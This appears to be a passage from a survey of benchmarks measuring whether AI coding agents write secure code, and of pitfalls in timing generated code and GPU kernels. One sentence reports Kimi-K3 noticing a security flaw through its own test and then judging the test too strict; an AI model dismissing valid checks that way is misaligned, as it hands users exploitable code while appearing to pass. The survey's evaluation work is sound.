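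Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, rather than by thinking about how someone might attack it. The examples support this, though the last two rows of the table cover only 15 vulnerabilities. The weakness types also explain much of the variation in the joint rate between languages, from 10% in PHP to 30% in C, because almost all the C tasks concern memory safety.

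### More turns did not bring more security

In LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and scored lower. These results suggest that agents do not find vulnerabilities simply by working longer.

Models differ in many other ways, so comparing solutions from the same model is more informative. For the same model and task size, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which spent noticeably more turns on their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

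An agent might still benefit from spending its extra turns attacking its own program, but it would also have to act on what it found. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and reported that Kimi-K3 sometimes noticed a security problem through its own tests and then decided that the test was too strict.

### Rising scores on SusVibes

Results from SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, cover a longer period because Endor Labs has kept running it on new models. Its tasks come from vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. An agent has to restore a missing feature, on average 175 lines of code in a project of 236,000 lines.

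In the original study, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness had the best result, with a functional pass rate of 57% and a joint rate of 11.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, with 200 tasks, the rates were 61.0% and 10.5%. Compagna repeated that experiment at Endor Labs and got 55.0% and 7.5%, so the rates can differ by a few points even when the model is the same.

Endor Labs scores 179 of the 200 tasks, excluding those with over-strict tests. It also counts a solution as a failure if the agent looked up the historical fix or recalled it from training. It doesn't tell the agent that the missing code is security-critical, but does ask it to follow security best practices. The agents can use the functional tests while they work but can't see the security tests.

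The following scores come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, its public ranking, and from later articles by the company:

| Date in 2026 | Agent harness and model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| March | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| June | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% |
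| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| November | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% |

Security has improved a great deal in these runs, most clearly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the joint rate rose from 20.1% to 34.1%. Endor Labs found no recalled or looked-up solutions from GPT-6 Astra and only one from its predecessor, so memory is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the newer model took about 1.8 times as long per task.

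Claude Fable 5.1's result also includes a case where searching the project clearly helped. In the home-automation program Home Assistant, the missing code had to make an error log available over the web. The original version let anyone on the network read the log. According to Compagna, the agent read the code that serves files, found that it skips the login check, and served the log through a route that requires a login. A model that saw only the file to be completed would have had to guess that the check was skipped.

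But most working code is still vulnerable. Haynes (2026) notes in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that only 67 of Claude Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure. One secure solution repaired a flaw in the Vyper compiler, which had stored an array's new length before copying its contents. The order matters only when an array is assigned to itself, as in `a = [a[0], a[1], a[2]]`, because the new length can then make a bounds check pass when it should fail. The project's functional tests pass with either order, so an agent can't learn from them which one is safe.

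The sharp fall in the functional score in November probably doesn't reflect a loss of functional ability. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the historical fix, compared with 17 for Claude Fable 5.1. The extra removals are enough to account for the whole drop. The joint rate is level with Claude Fable 5.1's, which Endor Labs has since lowered by one task to 36.9%.

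Small differences on this ranking are not very reliable, because Endor Labs has revised many scores. Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* (2026) reported a joint rate of 22.9% for that model in Cursor, but by June the ranking showed 18.4%. Compagna attributes some of the revisions to scoring errors and to recalled or looked-up solutions that the company had missed.

Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. The ranking's page advertises the company's security product for coding agents. Endor Labs has a partnership with OpenAI, whose models it ranks, and its event page *LASCON XV* links to an announcement of joint work with Cursor. Independent replication would be welcome, especially where a partner ranks above its competitors, though none of this shows that the scores are biased.

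### The same model in a different agent harness

In one Endor Labs comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored higher in Cursor than in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it had a functional pass rate of 59.8% and a joint rate of 19.0%. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 72.6% and 29% in Cursor.

Twenty-five tasks had a secure solution only in Cursor. In 13 of them, the code from Claude Code worked but left the vulnerability open. The reverse happened only three times. In those 13 cases, the agent in Claude Code had usually identified the danger but missed one form of the attack or one place that needed protection.

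A task from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, shows how this can happen. The code stores files under names that users supply and must keep them inside one folder. In Claude Code, the agent's first draft checked everywhere that files stayed inside the folder, including in the function that lists files. The harness rejected the draft because the agent had not read the file it was about to overwrite. When the agent rewrote the code, it left the check out of the listing function. In Cursor, the code kept the check in that function.

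A single case like this may be luck, since each harness ran each task only once. Judging by the totals, about seven tasks had a secure solution only in Claude Code and 25 only in Cursor, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance alone. But the two sets of runs differed in more than the harness. Some Claude Code runs timed out, and Endor Labs removed more recalled solutions from Claude Code's results (38, against about 30 from Cursor's). Cursor also switched between versions of the model with and without extended reasoning.

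For earlier models, the choice of harness mattered less to security:

| Model | Functional, maker's harness | Functional, Cursor | Joint, maker's harness | Joint, Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 84.9% | 22.4% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 75.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.9% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 84.9% | 10.6% | 11.2% |

Cursor was ahead in each of these comparisons, but by no more than about six points in joint rate. With GPT-5.5, it produced much more working code but hardly any more code that was both working and secure. Gemini 3 Pro did better in Claude Code, with a joint rate of 9.5%, than in Cursor, with 5.6%. A developer who uses a different harness from the one tested should therefore expect a different result.

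### Four models in the Weather Report study

Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, paid for a study of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models by the research organisation The Weather Report. The study combined SusVibes with CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, though, the researchers kept full control of the design and conclusions.

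The models' functional pass rates were 83% to 95%. The study's other main figure is 24% to 36%, but published accounts differ on what it measures. Checkmarx describes it as the secure share of the working code, while Lagonsin describes it as the share of all answers that were both working and secure. Checkmarx's reading is more likely, because Lagonsin also says that about two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers were vulnerable, which leaves about a quarter to a third of them secure.

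The choice makes little practical difference, since the joint rate is 20% to 34% if the range is a share of working code and 24% to 36% if it is a share of all answers.

The study also suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. In several cases a model's planning notes included the right defence, but it still wrote vulnerable code. Asking for more reasoning didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Steps aimed at security helped more. When the model first had to write a threat model, a description of who might attack the program and how, the share of secure and working answers rose to 43% to 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47% to 56%, although the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

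### Why SusVibes scores have passed LSCBench's

The best joint rate is 37.4% on SusVibes and 25.1% on LSCBench. The main reason is that Wu and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Two older models have run on both benchmarks in the same agent harness, and both scored higher on LSCBench:

| Model and agent harness | Joint pass rate, SusVibes | Joint pass rate, LSCBench |
|---|---|---|
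| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 20.1% | 24.7% |

The comparison for Claude Fable 5 depends on whether recalled fixes count. Endor Labs removed many of them and would have reported 31.8% with them included. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost none, so its figures are easier to compare. Judging by those figures, LSCBench seems, if anything, easier for that model, even though only Endor Labs' prompts ask for good security practice. Adding one sentence about security to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate on LSCBench by another 21.5 points. The newest models would therefore probably beat 25% on LSCBench too, though these figures don't show by how much.

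A new application can also be built on safer components than an old project with a known weakness. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build a web application, without specifying its security settings, and ran 33 exploit tests. The applications passed 92% to 96% of the tests when built with the Python framework FastAPI and 73% to 75% when built with the JavaScript framework Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

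These percentages are based on individual tests, so they look much better than a joint pass rate, which requires every attack to fail. Failing 4% to 8% of 33 tests means that one to three attacks succeeded, compared with eight or nine for Next.js.

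## The effect of security reminders, project context and further attempts

Most of the low security scores come from requests that didn't mention security. Farinha distinguishes two possible reasons for such a score. In a specification failure, the model can write the secure version but fails to infer that the task needs it. In a capability failure, it can't write the secure version even when it is told what to prevent. Changing the model's input while keeping the tests the same helps show which failure occurred.

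### A general reminder

Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents on all 450 LSCBench tasks. They added one sentence to each request, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" as well as functional, without naming any specific weakness.

| Model | Functional pass rate with reminder (change) | Joint pass rate with reminder (change) | Secure share of working code, before and after |
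|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% (−1.5) | 46.2% (+21.5) | 28%, 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% (+0.5) | 38.2% (+16.9) | 24%, 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% (+2.5) | 37.6% (+15.6) | 25%, 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.4% (−3.2) | 19.1% (+1.1) | 24%, 27% |

With the sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code for 208 tasks, more than the 198 that all six agents in the main test had managed between them.

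The reminder closed 29% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score, about a fifth of the gap for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The request probably accounts for more of the gap than these percentages, because the agents still had to work out for themselves what the danger was. The three agents that improved reached joint rates of about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety. They still did poorly on information exposure and server-side request forgery, where someone has to decide which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

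A reminder helped single answers far less in CASE-Bench. When Yu and colleagues added a general security instruction to the prompt that showed only the unfinished file, the joint rate rose from 12.6% to 13.9%. The functional rate fell by 1.8 points because some of the code now rejected harmless input.

The difference has several plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them. An agent can act on a reminder by searching the project for existing checks or by attacking its own code, while a model that sees one file and answers once can do neither. The LSCBench models are also newer and ran at their highest reasoning settings, and the tasks and the wording of the reminders differ too. Finding out which of these matters would require running the same models on the same tasks, with and without tools and with and without the reminder.

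A security reminder doesn't always help an agent much. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 short CWEval tasks. When the prompt asked for secure as well as functional code, 87.9% of sessions produced code that was both, compared with 86.7% when it asked only for functional code. The difference was three sessions in 240, and the share that produced functional code fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. But there was little room for improvement, and these tasks have no surrounding project to search.

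A reminder can also do harm. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a general reminder lowered the joint rate of one small model, Qwen3-32B, from 22.2% to 11.1%, but raised that of another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 28.9% to 44.4%. These figures come from only nine tasks, each repeated five times.

### Naming the weakness

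BaxBench includes a prompt that lists the weaknesses its tests will check. The paper calls this prompt unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. In the published results, this prompt raises Claude Opus 4.5's joint rate from 56.1% to 68.6%. With the prompt, 81% of the applications work. About 12% of all applications therefore work but are still exploited, which makes them capability failures in Farinha's sense.

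Such a score measures what a model can do when someone else has already identified the danger. It doesn't predict how well the model would do with only a general security reminder, and it covers only the weaknesses on the list.

Farinha also tried a middle course, in which software selected security requirements from a handbook after reading the task but not the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each of 28 applications in a single answer:

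| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements selected from the task | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Tested weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The selected requirements made the working code about as secure as naming the weaknesses did, but fewer applications worked, mostly because of disputed test values such as the password `pass1`. With one attempt at each of 28 tasks, the difference between 17 and 18 successes is too small to be meaningful.

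The requirements also changed the applications in ways that no test measured. Of the 28 applications, 16 limited the rate or size of requests, and 21 switched off the automatic documentation of their interface. None did either without the requirements. A user might welcome the limits but still want the documentation. The requirements also had gaps. None of the 41 requirements for one application addressed slow regular expressions, and the code failed the test for that attack. It passed when the prompt named the weakness.

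### Code from elsewhere in the project

A request can also contain too little of the project. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing only the extra code in the prompt, keeping the CASE-Bench tasks, the models and the instructions the same. For each task, experts had marked the attack path from untrusted input to the operation where it does damage, and the *safeguards*, which are the code that defines or enforces the relevant security rule.

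| Extra project code in the prompt | Average tokens | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| As much of the project as fits | 118,000 | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Code selected by Claude Code's search | 7,200 | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| Attack path and its checks, found by program analysis | 4,100 | 61.2% | 18.1% |
| Safeguards and attack path marked by experts | 2,700 | 62.3% | 24.8% |

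The code that experts selected added 12.2 points with the fewest tokens, while forty times as much unselected code added nothing. The experts had studied each vulnerability, so an ordinary user doesn't have such a selection. Program analysis achieved a little under half that gain without the experts.

In further experiments with three of the models, Yu and colleagues removed one type of safeguard at a time from the experts' selection. The joint rate fell by 8.1 points without the project's safe functions, 6.7 without its input checks, 5.2 without its access policies and 3.9 without the rules that callers must follow. Replacing the removed code with irrelevant code of the same length caused nearly the same losses, so the shorter prompt didn't explain them. More than half of the secure answers lost this way still worked but became exploitable, and the rest stopped working.

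Real projects also contain bad examples. In 74 tasks, another part of the project handled the same kind of input without protection. Adding one such example to the experts' selection raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still in the prompt. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. This may be why larger prompts don't help. For one retrieval method, increasing the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the joint rate from 16.6% to 14.6%, and at the higher limit 90% of the prompts contained an unprotected example. Models also overlook safeguards in long prompts. Moving the safeguard to the middle reduced performance by 0.6 points in a prompt of 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points in one of 64,000.

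The permission task from the medical-records system OpenEMR shows several of these effects. The missing code handles requests to amend a patient's record and should begin by checking for a permission called `amendment`. The visible file checks a different permission, `trans`, but only to decide whether the form is read-only. Two neighbouring pages have no check. The correct permission is used on a separate page to control access to part of the display.

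Each type of prompt produced 18 attempts. When the model saw only the visible file, none were secure. Methods that looked for similar code mostly found neighbouring code that was unprotected, and no method designed to make the code work better produced more than three secure answers. General security advice produced one. The models that followed it either checked only that the user had logged in, which the attacker had done, or required administrator rights, which shut out the clinicians. Tracing the request from its form to the database revealed the right permission and led to six secure answers. The context that experts selected led to 12. Four more attempts with that context checked the right permission, but only after the program had processed the request.

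### What remains when the information is there

Missing information therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The experts' selection included the necessary information for all but eight tasks, but 60% of the working code that models wrote with it was exploitable. Models more often ignored safeguards or used them wrongly when the prompt contained more of them.

Agents seldom look for the safeguards themselves. Yu and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, and 9% of their searches named a security concept. Their joint rates, 16% to 18%, were about the same as those of single answers with retrieved code, but the agents cost $0.91 to $1.41 per attempt, compared with $0.05 to $0.09 for the single answers. A reminder might help agents by changing what they search for, although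 nobody has measured that either.

Training can change this behaviour even when the request stays the same. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the unstated security requirement. They then trained Qwen on examples of security planning, secure coding and security testing, and then on its own attempts. Its joint rate on BaxBench rose by 6.9 points. Training only on finished secure solutions improved functional correctness but didn't reliably improve security.

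### Choosing among several answers

Further attempts can involve choosing among independent answers, reviewing an answer, or repairing it after tests. Choosing helps most when a model's failures vary from one attempt to the next. In the self-evaluation paper, GPT-OSS-20B's joint rate on CWEval was 53.6% with one answer and 75.6% with the best of five. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 81.2% and 87.4%.

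In Claude Code, with the prompt about function, taking the best of five sessions raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate only from 86.7% to 87.5%. The code for six of the 48 tasks was insecure in every session, so choosing among sessions couldn't have helped with those tasks. The best-of-five figures are pass@5 scores, which assume that the best attempt is always chosen, so a user without the benchmark's hidden tests would do worse.

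### Self-review and self-written tests

A system can instead check its answer before the user sees it. The October 2026 self-evaluation paper presents SecGent, which works as follows:

1. It searches the CWE catalogue for the five weaknesses most relevant to the task.
2. A testing agent writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists.
3. A coding agent receives the task and the five weakness descriptions, but not the tests, and writes the code.
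4. The system runs the tests and returns any failures to the coding agent, which can attempt up to two repairs.
5. It keeps a repair only if the code passes a test that it failed before and still passes the others.

On all 119 CWEval tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had these results, with each task repeated five times:

| Method | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84.7% | 81.2% |
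| Review by a second agent, up to three rounds | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| SecGent before repairs | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| SecGent after repairs | 92.8% | 92.1% |

About three-quarters of SecGent's gain came before any test feedback. For 89% of the tasks, the five weakness descriptions included the one that CWEval tests, so the method comes close to naming the weakness. But unlike BaxBench's list, SecGent's descriptions came from a search based on the task alone.

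Across five models and 2,975 programs, SecGent kept 291 repairs, of which 71 turned a failure into working, secure code and 11 did the reverse. The successful repairs mostly fixed functionality, since the original code hadn't worked in 66 of the 71 cases.

Bad tests caused some of the losses. One task was to return the output of `ls -l` for a directory. The model's test wrongly required the directory's own name in the list, so the repair added a made-up entry to output that was already correct. SecGent also uses more model calls than a plain request. Writing the tests, code and repairs for one program can take five calls, on top of those needed to find the weaknesses.

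### Security tests as part of the request

Better tests might lead to better repairs. In August 2026, Liang and colleagues published a study in which models received tests that the researchers had prepared. They used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks and split each task's tests into visible and hidden sets that covered different behaviour. They tested four Qwen models and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with extended reasoning turned off in the models that offered it.

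Showing the visible tests at the start raised the joint rate on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. It helped in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and hurt in two. The largest gain was from 22.2% to 73.3%, and one of the losses was from 89.1% to 81.8%. With so few tasks, none of the differences between methods in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

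Liang and colleagues also returned test failures to models that had started without the tests. Every comparison began from the same initial program, so any change came from the repair. Among 465 programs, feedback that put security failures first turned 80 failures into successes and no successes into failures. Sending the complete error logs turned 83 failures into successes and three successes into failures. Half of the 80 repairs fixed a security flaw in code that already worked, compared with five of SecGent's 71. This difference may be because the researchers' tests were better than those the models wrote, but the models and tasks also differed.

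Feedback from visible tests can't help a model fix a flaw that those tests miss. When models saw the visible tests at the start, 18.8% of the programs that passed all of those tests failed the hidden tests. In one combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed every visible test in all 55 runs, so it received no feedback, yet only 81.8% of its programs passed the hidden tests.

The feedback required only 0.8 extra model calls and about 200 tokens per program. Preparing the tests took more work. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers had to build secure and deliberately vulnerable programs to validate the tests, and three doctoral students reviewed the results by hand.

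### Repeated revision

Further rounds can add or remove flaws, depending partly on what the model is asked to do in each. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave five older open models three rounds to fix problems that a static analyser had reported. The share of programs rated secure rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, mostly in the first round. But they used the same analyser for the feedback and the score, and they did not test whether the revised code still worked.

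Asking a model to improve code in general is riskier. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise programs ten times with several aims, including function, speed and security. In 43.7% of the 96 series of revisions, the last version had more vulnerabilities than the first. Prompts that asked for stronger security reduced this to 28.6%. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) also describes models introducing new flaws while fixing obvious ones at the user's request.

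A static analyser isn't enough to prevent this. Chen and colleagues rejected every revision that triggered a new warning, but the share of series with hidden damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser could detect dangerous code but not the deletion of an input check. The share fell to 2.1% with their full system, which also records important checks and rejects revisions that remove them. These studies used old models, so their rates may not apply to current ones.

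### Which aids still count as one-shot

Most of these aids still need only one request and one submission, but some require knowledge or preparation that an ordinary user doesn't have.

| Aid | One-shot? | What a claim should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | Yes | The wording |
| Named weakness | Yes | That someone identified the danger in advance |
| Project code found by software | Yes | The retrieval method and token limit |
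| Safeguards or tests prepared by people | Yes | The human work before the request |
| Self-review or repair before submission | Yes, as an agent result | The number of rounds and the cost |
| Several answers, with the system choosing one by its own checks | Yes, as an agent result | The number of answers and the method of choice |
| Several answers, with the benchmark's hidden tests choosing one | No | That the score is pass@k |
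| Revision after the user has seen the result | No | The number of requests |

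## Measuring the speed of generated code

A functional or security test should give the same result each time, but a program's running time varies between runs, even on the same input. This happens because the operating system interrupts the program, the processor changes its clock speed, and data may or may not still be in fast cache memory. The reliability of a measured speed-up therefore depends on how the running times were measured.

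### From a correct program to a speed-up

Suppose someone wants to know whether a generated ZIP endpoint is faster than a baseline that stores the file names in a set. A careful comparison has six steps:

1. Check that both programs are correct. A program that fails a functional test gets no speed score.
2. Choose the inputs and the baseline, because the speed-up depends on both.
3. Run each program several times without recording the result, so that one-off costs such as loading a library don't count.
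4. Time both programs repeatedly. Alternating between them prevents a gradual change in the machine from favouring one.
5. Compare the two sets of times. A single time from each program can't show whether the difference is larger than the noise.
6. Combine the results from all the tasks, and report how many programs failed the first step.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) automates steps 3 to 5 for 102 tasks, each based on a performance improvement to one of three Python data libraries. Some functions finish too quickly to time individually, so the harness first estimates the running time and then groups enough calls to fill about 0.3 seconds, plus a 20% margin. For a function that takes 2 milliseconds, it groups 0.3 × 1.2 / 0.002 = 180 calls and counts the median of their times as one measurement.

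Warm-up ends when the standard deviation of the last four timings is below 8% of their mean, or after 12 calls. The harness then takes 5 to 12 measurements, stopping early if the 90% confidence interval for the mean is no wider than 10% of the mean or if time runs out. It repeats the whole process in fresh containers. A change in speed counts only if it is at least twice as large as the widest interval. If that interval is 5% of the mean, a program must be at least 10% faster to count as an improvement.

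Short measurements can be too noisy to be useful. A presentation at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describes a test of a Java web application with 20 seconds of warm-up and 15 seconds of measurement. The results had a standard deviation of 11.8% of the mean and produced many false positives. At that level of variation, comparing two programs with even 30 runs of each would leave a standard error of about 3% in the difference between their means, so a real improvement of 5% could easily go undetected.

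Warm-up also hides a delay that some users experience. A web server loads its libraries once and then handles thousands of requests, but a command-line tool may load them every time someone runs it, in which case the first run is the relevant one to measure.

### Four benchmarks that missed their own improvements

EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury are popular benchmarks for the speed of generated Python functions. Each task comes with an ordinary solution as the baseline and an optimised one meant to show that a faster program is possible. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the optimised solutions are faster on the benchmarks' own inputs by running both solutions to all 1,538 tasks 30 times each.

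| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per program in the original method | Optimised solutions significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| All four | 1,538 | | 94 (6.11%) |

They compared the times with the Mann-Whitney test, which in effect pairs every run of one program with every run of the other and counts how often each is faster. With 30 runs of each, there are 900 pairs, and two equally fast programs should win about 450 each. The optimised program counted as faster if it won so many pairs that chance would produce that result less than 5% of the time. About one in 20 comparisons of equally fast programs would still pass by luck, but 92 of the 94 differences were large by a standard measure of effect size, and luck would produce only one or two differences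 that large in 1,538 comparisons.

The test checked only for improvements, so the other 1,444 optimised solutions include any that were slower than the ordinary ones, timed out, or failed tests that the ordinary ones passed. Some may well be slower, because an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote EffiBench's optimised solutions.

To find out why so few improvements showed up, two of the researchers read the code for 308 of these 1,444 tasks. In 99 of them, the optimised solution had no meaningful change. Fifteen of those solutions were identical to the ordinary one, and most of the rest only renamed variables or reorganised the code. In the other 209 tasks, the optimised solution used a better algorithm or data structure, but the benefit didn't show up on the benchmark's inputs.

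Mercury's task 509 shows how noise can look like an improvement. Mercury chose its optimised solutions using the recorded running times of programs that people had submitted to the programming exercise website LeetCode. For this task, the "faster" program only reorders some conditions and uses `elif`, which shouldn't noticeably affect its speed. In 30 runs, it was faster in about 55% of the pairwise comparisons, which is well within the range of chance (p = 0.18), so its better recorded time on LeetCode was probably luck.

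Small inputs have the opposite effect and hide real improvements. One Enamel task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, so its work grows with the cube of the list's length. The optimised one goes through pairs and looks up the third number in a set, so its work grows with the square. If no such group exists, they do this much work:

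| Length of list | Groups checked by the cubic program | Lookups by the quadratic program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,499 |

On a list of four numbers, the better algorithm does slightly more work, and both programs finish within microseconds. The longest list in Enamel's tests for this task has six numbers.

Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests. One agent wrote inputs meant to slow down inefficient code, another diagnosed tests that failed, and a third repaired them. For the task of finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, the original inputs had at most ten characters and the new ones up to a million. The researchers tried this on 1,345 tasks, after excluding the 99 without a meaningful change. They found a significant improvement in 24.0% of the 1,345 tasks using tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1,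 and in 25.4% using tests written by GPT-4o.

The new tests showed an improvement in just under half of the 209 tasks with a better algorithm or data structure. Some of the others may need still larger inputs, and some tests were unusable because the agent had targeted a helper function that the optimised solution doesn't have. With better inputs, the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was significantly faster than the ordinary solution rose from 10% to about 45%. Finding no difference on the original benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model writes slow code.

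### Timing code on a graphics processor

Many speed benchmarks test *kernels*, which are programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The best known of these benchmarks is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In each of its 250 tasks, a model receives code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster version. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

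A GPU works *asynchronously*. The main processor puts a kernel in a queue and carries on without waiting for the result, so this obvious way of timing a kernel is wrong:

```python
start = time.perf_counter()
y = kernel(x)                          # only puts the work in the queue
elapsed = time.perf_counter() - start
```

The clock may stop before the GPU has finished, or even started. Calling `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before reading the clock each time makes the main processor wait until the GPU is idle. A better method is to place two *events* in the GPU's queue, one before the kernel and one after it, and have the GPU record the time when it reaches each one.

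Warm-up matters even more here. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call to a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds, most of it spent loading a library, and the next took 22.4 microseconds. If a harness warmed up only one of two identical programs, it could report that program as more than 100 times faster.

Timing a single call can also mislead, because the measurement includes the main processor's wait for the GPU. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports that this wait made one program's slowest runs look four times slower, although the kernel's own time was steady. Timing several calls together and dividing the total by their number fixed this. The same study alternated between programs, because the GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz in one session. Running one program entirely before the other would have made the later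 one look much faster.

Alternating doesn't remove every effect of the clock. An optimised program often uses less power, which lets the GPU run at a higher clock speed and exaggerates the improvement. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) puts the usual variation between measurements at 5% to 15% and recommends fixing the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain. Both programs need the same setting. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, fixes the clock at a low speed by default, and *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that this made kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower. If the baseline were timed in the profiler and an identical kernel outside it, the second would look about 1.8 times faster.

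Caching can also distort measurements. Mao, in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, explains that a kernel called repeatedly on the same data may read it from the GPU's cache, whereas a real application may have to fetch new data from slower main memory. *Xe-Forge* (2026) clears the cache before each run. Sul and Ré (2026), in *ThunderKittens 2.0*, found that clearing the cache increases the measured time, so they switch between several sets of inputs that together are at least three times as large as the cache. With a 128 MB cache and 50 MB of input per set, that takes eight sets.

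Sul and Ré also use 500 warm-up runs, 100 runs timed between two GPU events, and a short pause before the next program to let the GPU cool. They estimate that such choices can change a result by up to 10%. The input values also affect the measured speed. One NVIDIA tool seemed to make kernels much faster because it rounded the inputs to whole numbers, which reduces power use and lets the GPU keep a higher clock speed. A reported speed-up of 1.05 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the method.

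### How close is close enough?

A fast kernel rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the original. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Tests therefore accept any result within a *tolerance*. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a result r if it differs from the expected value e by at most 0.001 + 0.001 × |e|.

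This works well when the expected values are around 1, but if they are all below 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR removed 43 tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark, some because their outputs were too small for the tolerance to be meaningful. A tolerance can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues expect rounding errors of about 0.0006 from large sums on a GPU, so a limit of 0.0001 would fail some correct kernels.

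The inputs also affect the size of the errors. One kernel by GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula requires only one pass through the data, but it can lose most of the accurate digits when the two numbers are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, but rose to 0.236 when the researchers tripled the inputs.

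### Speed-ups too good to be true

The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Its example is multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an NVIDIA H100, with two bytes per number:

- The standard method needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
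- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 MB. At 3.35 TB per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

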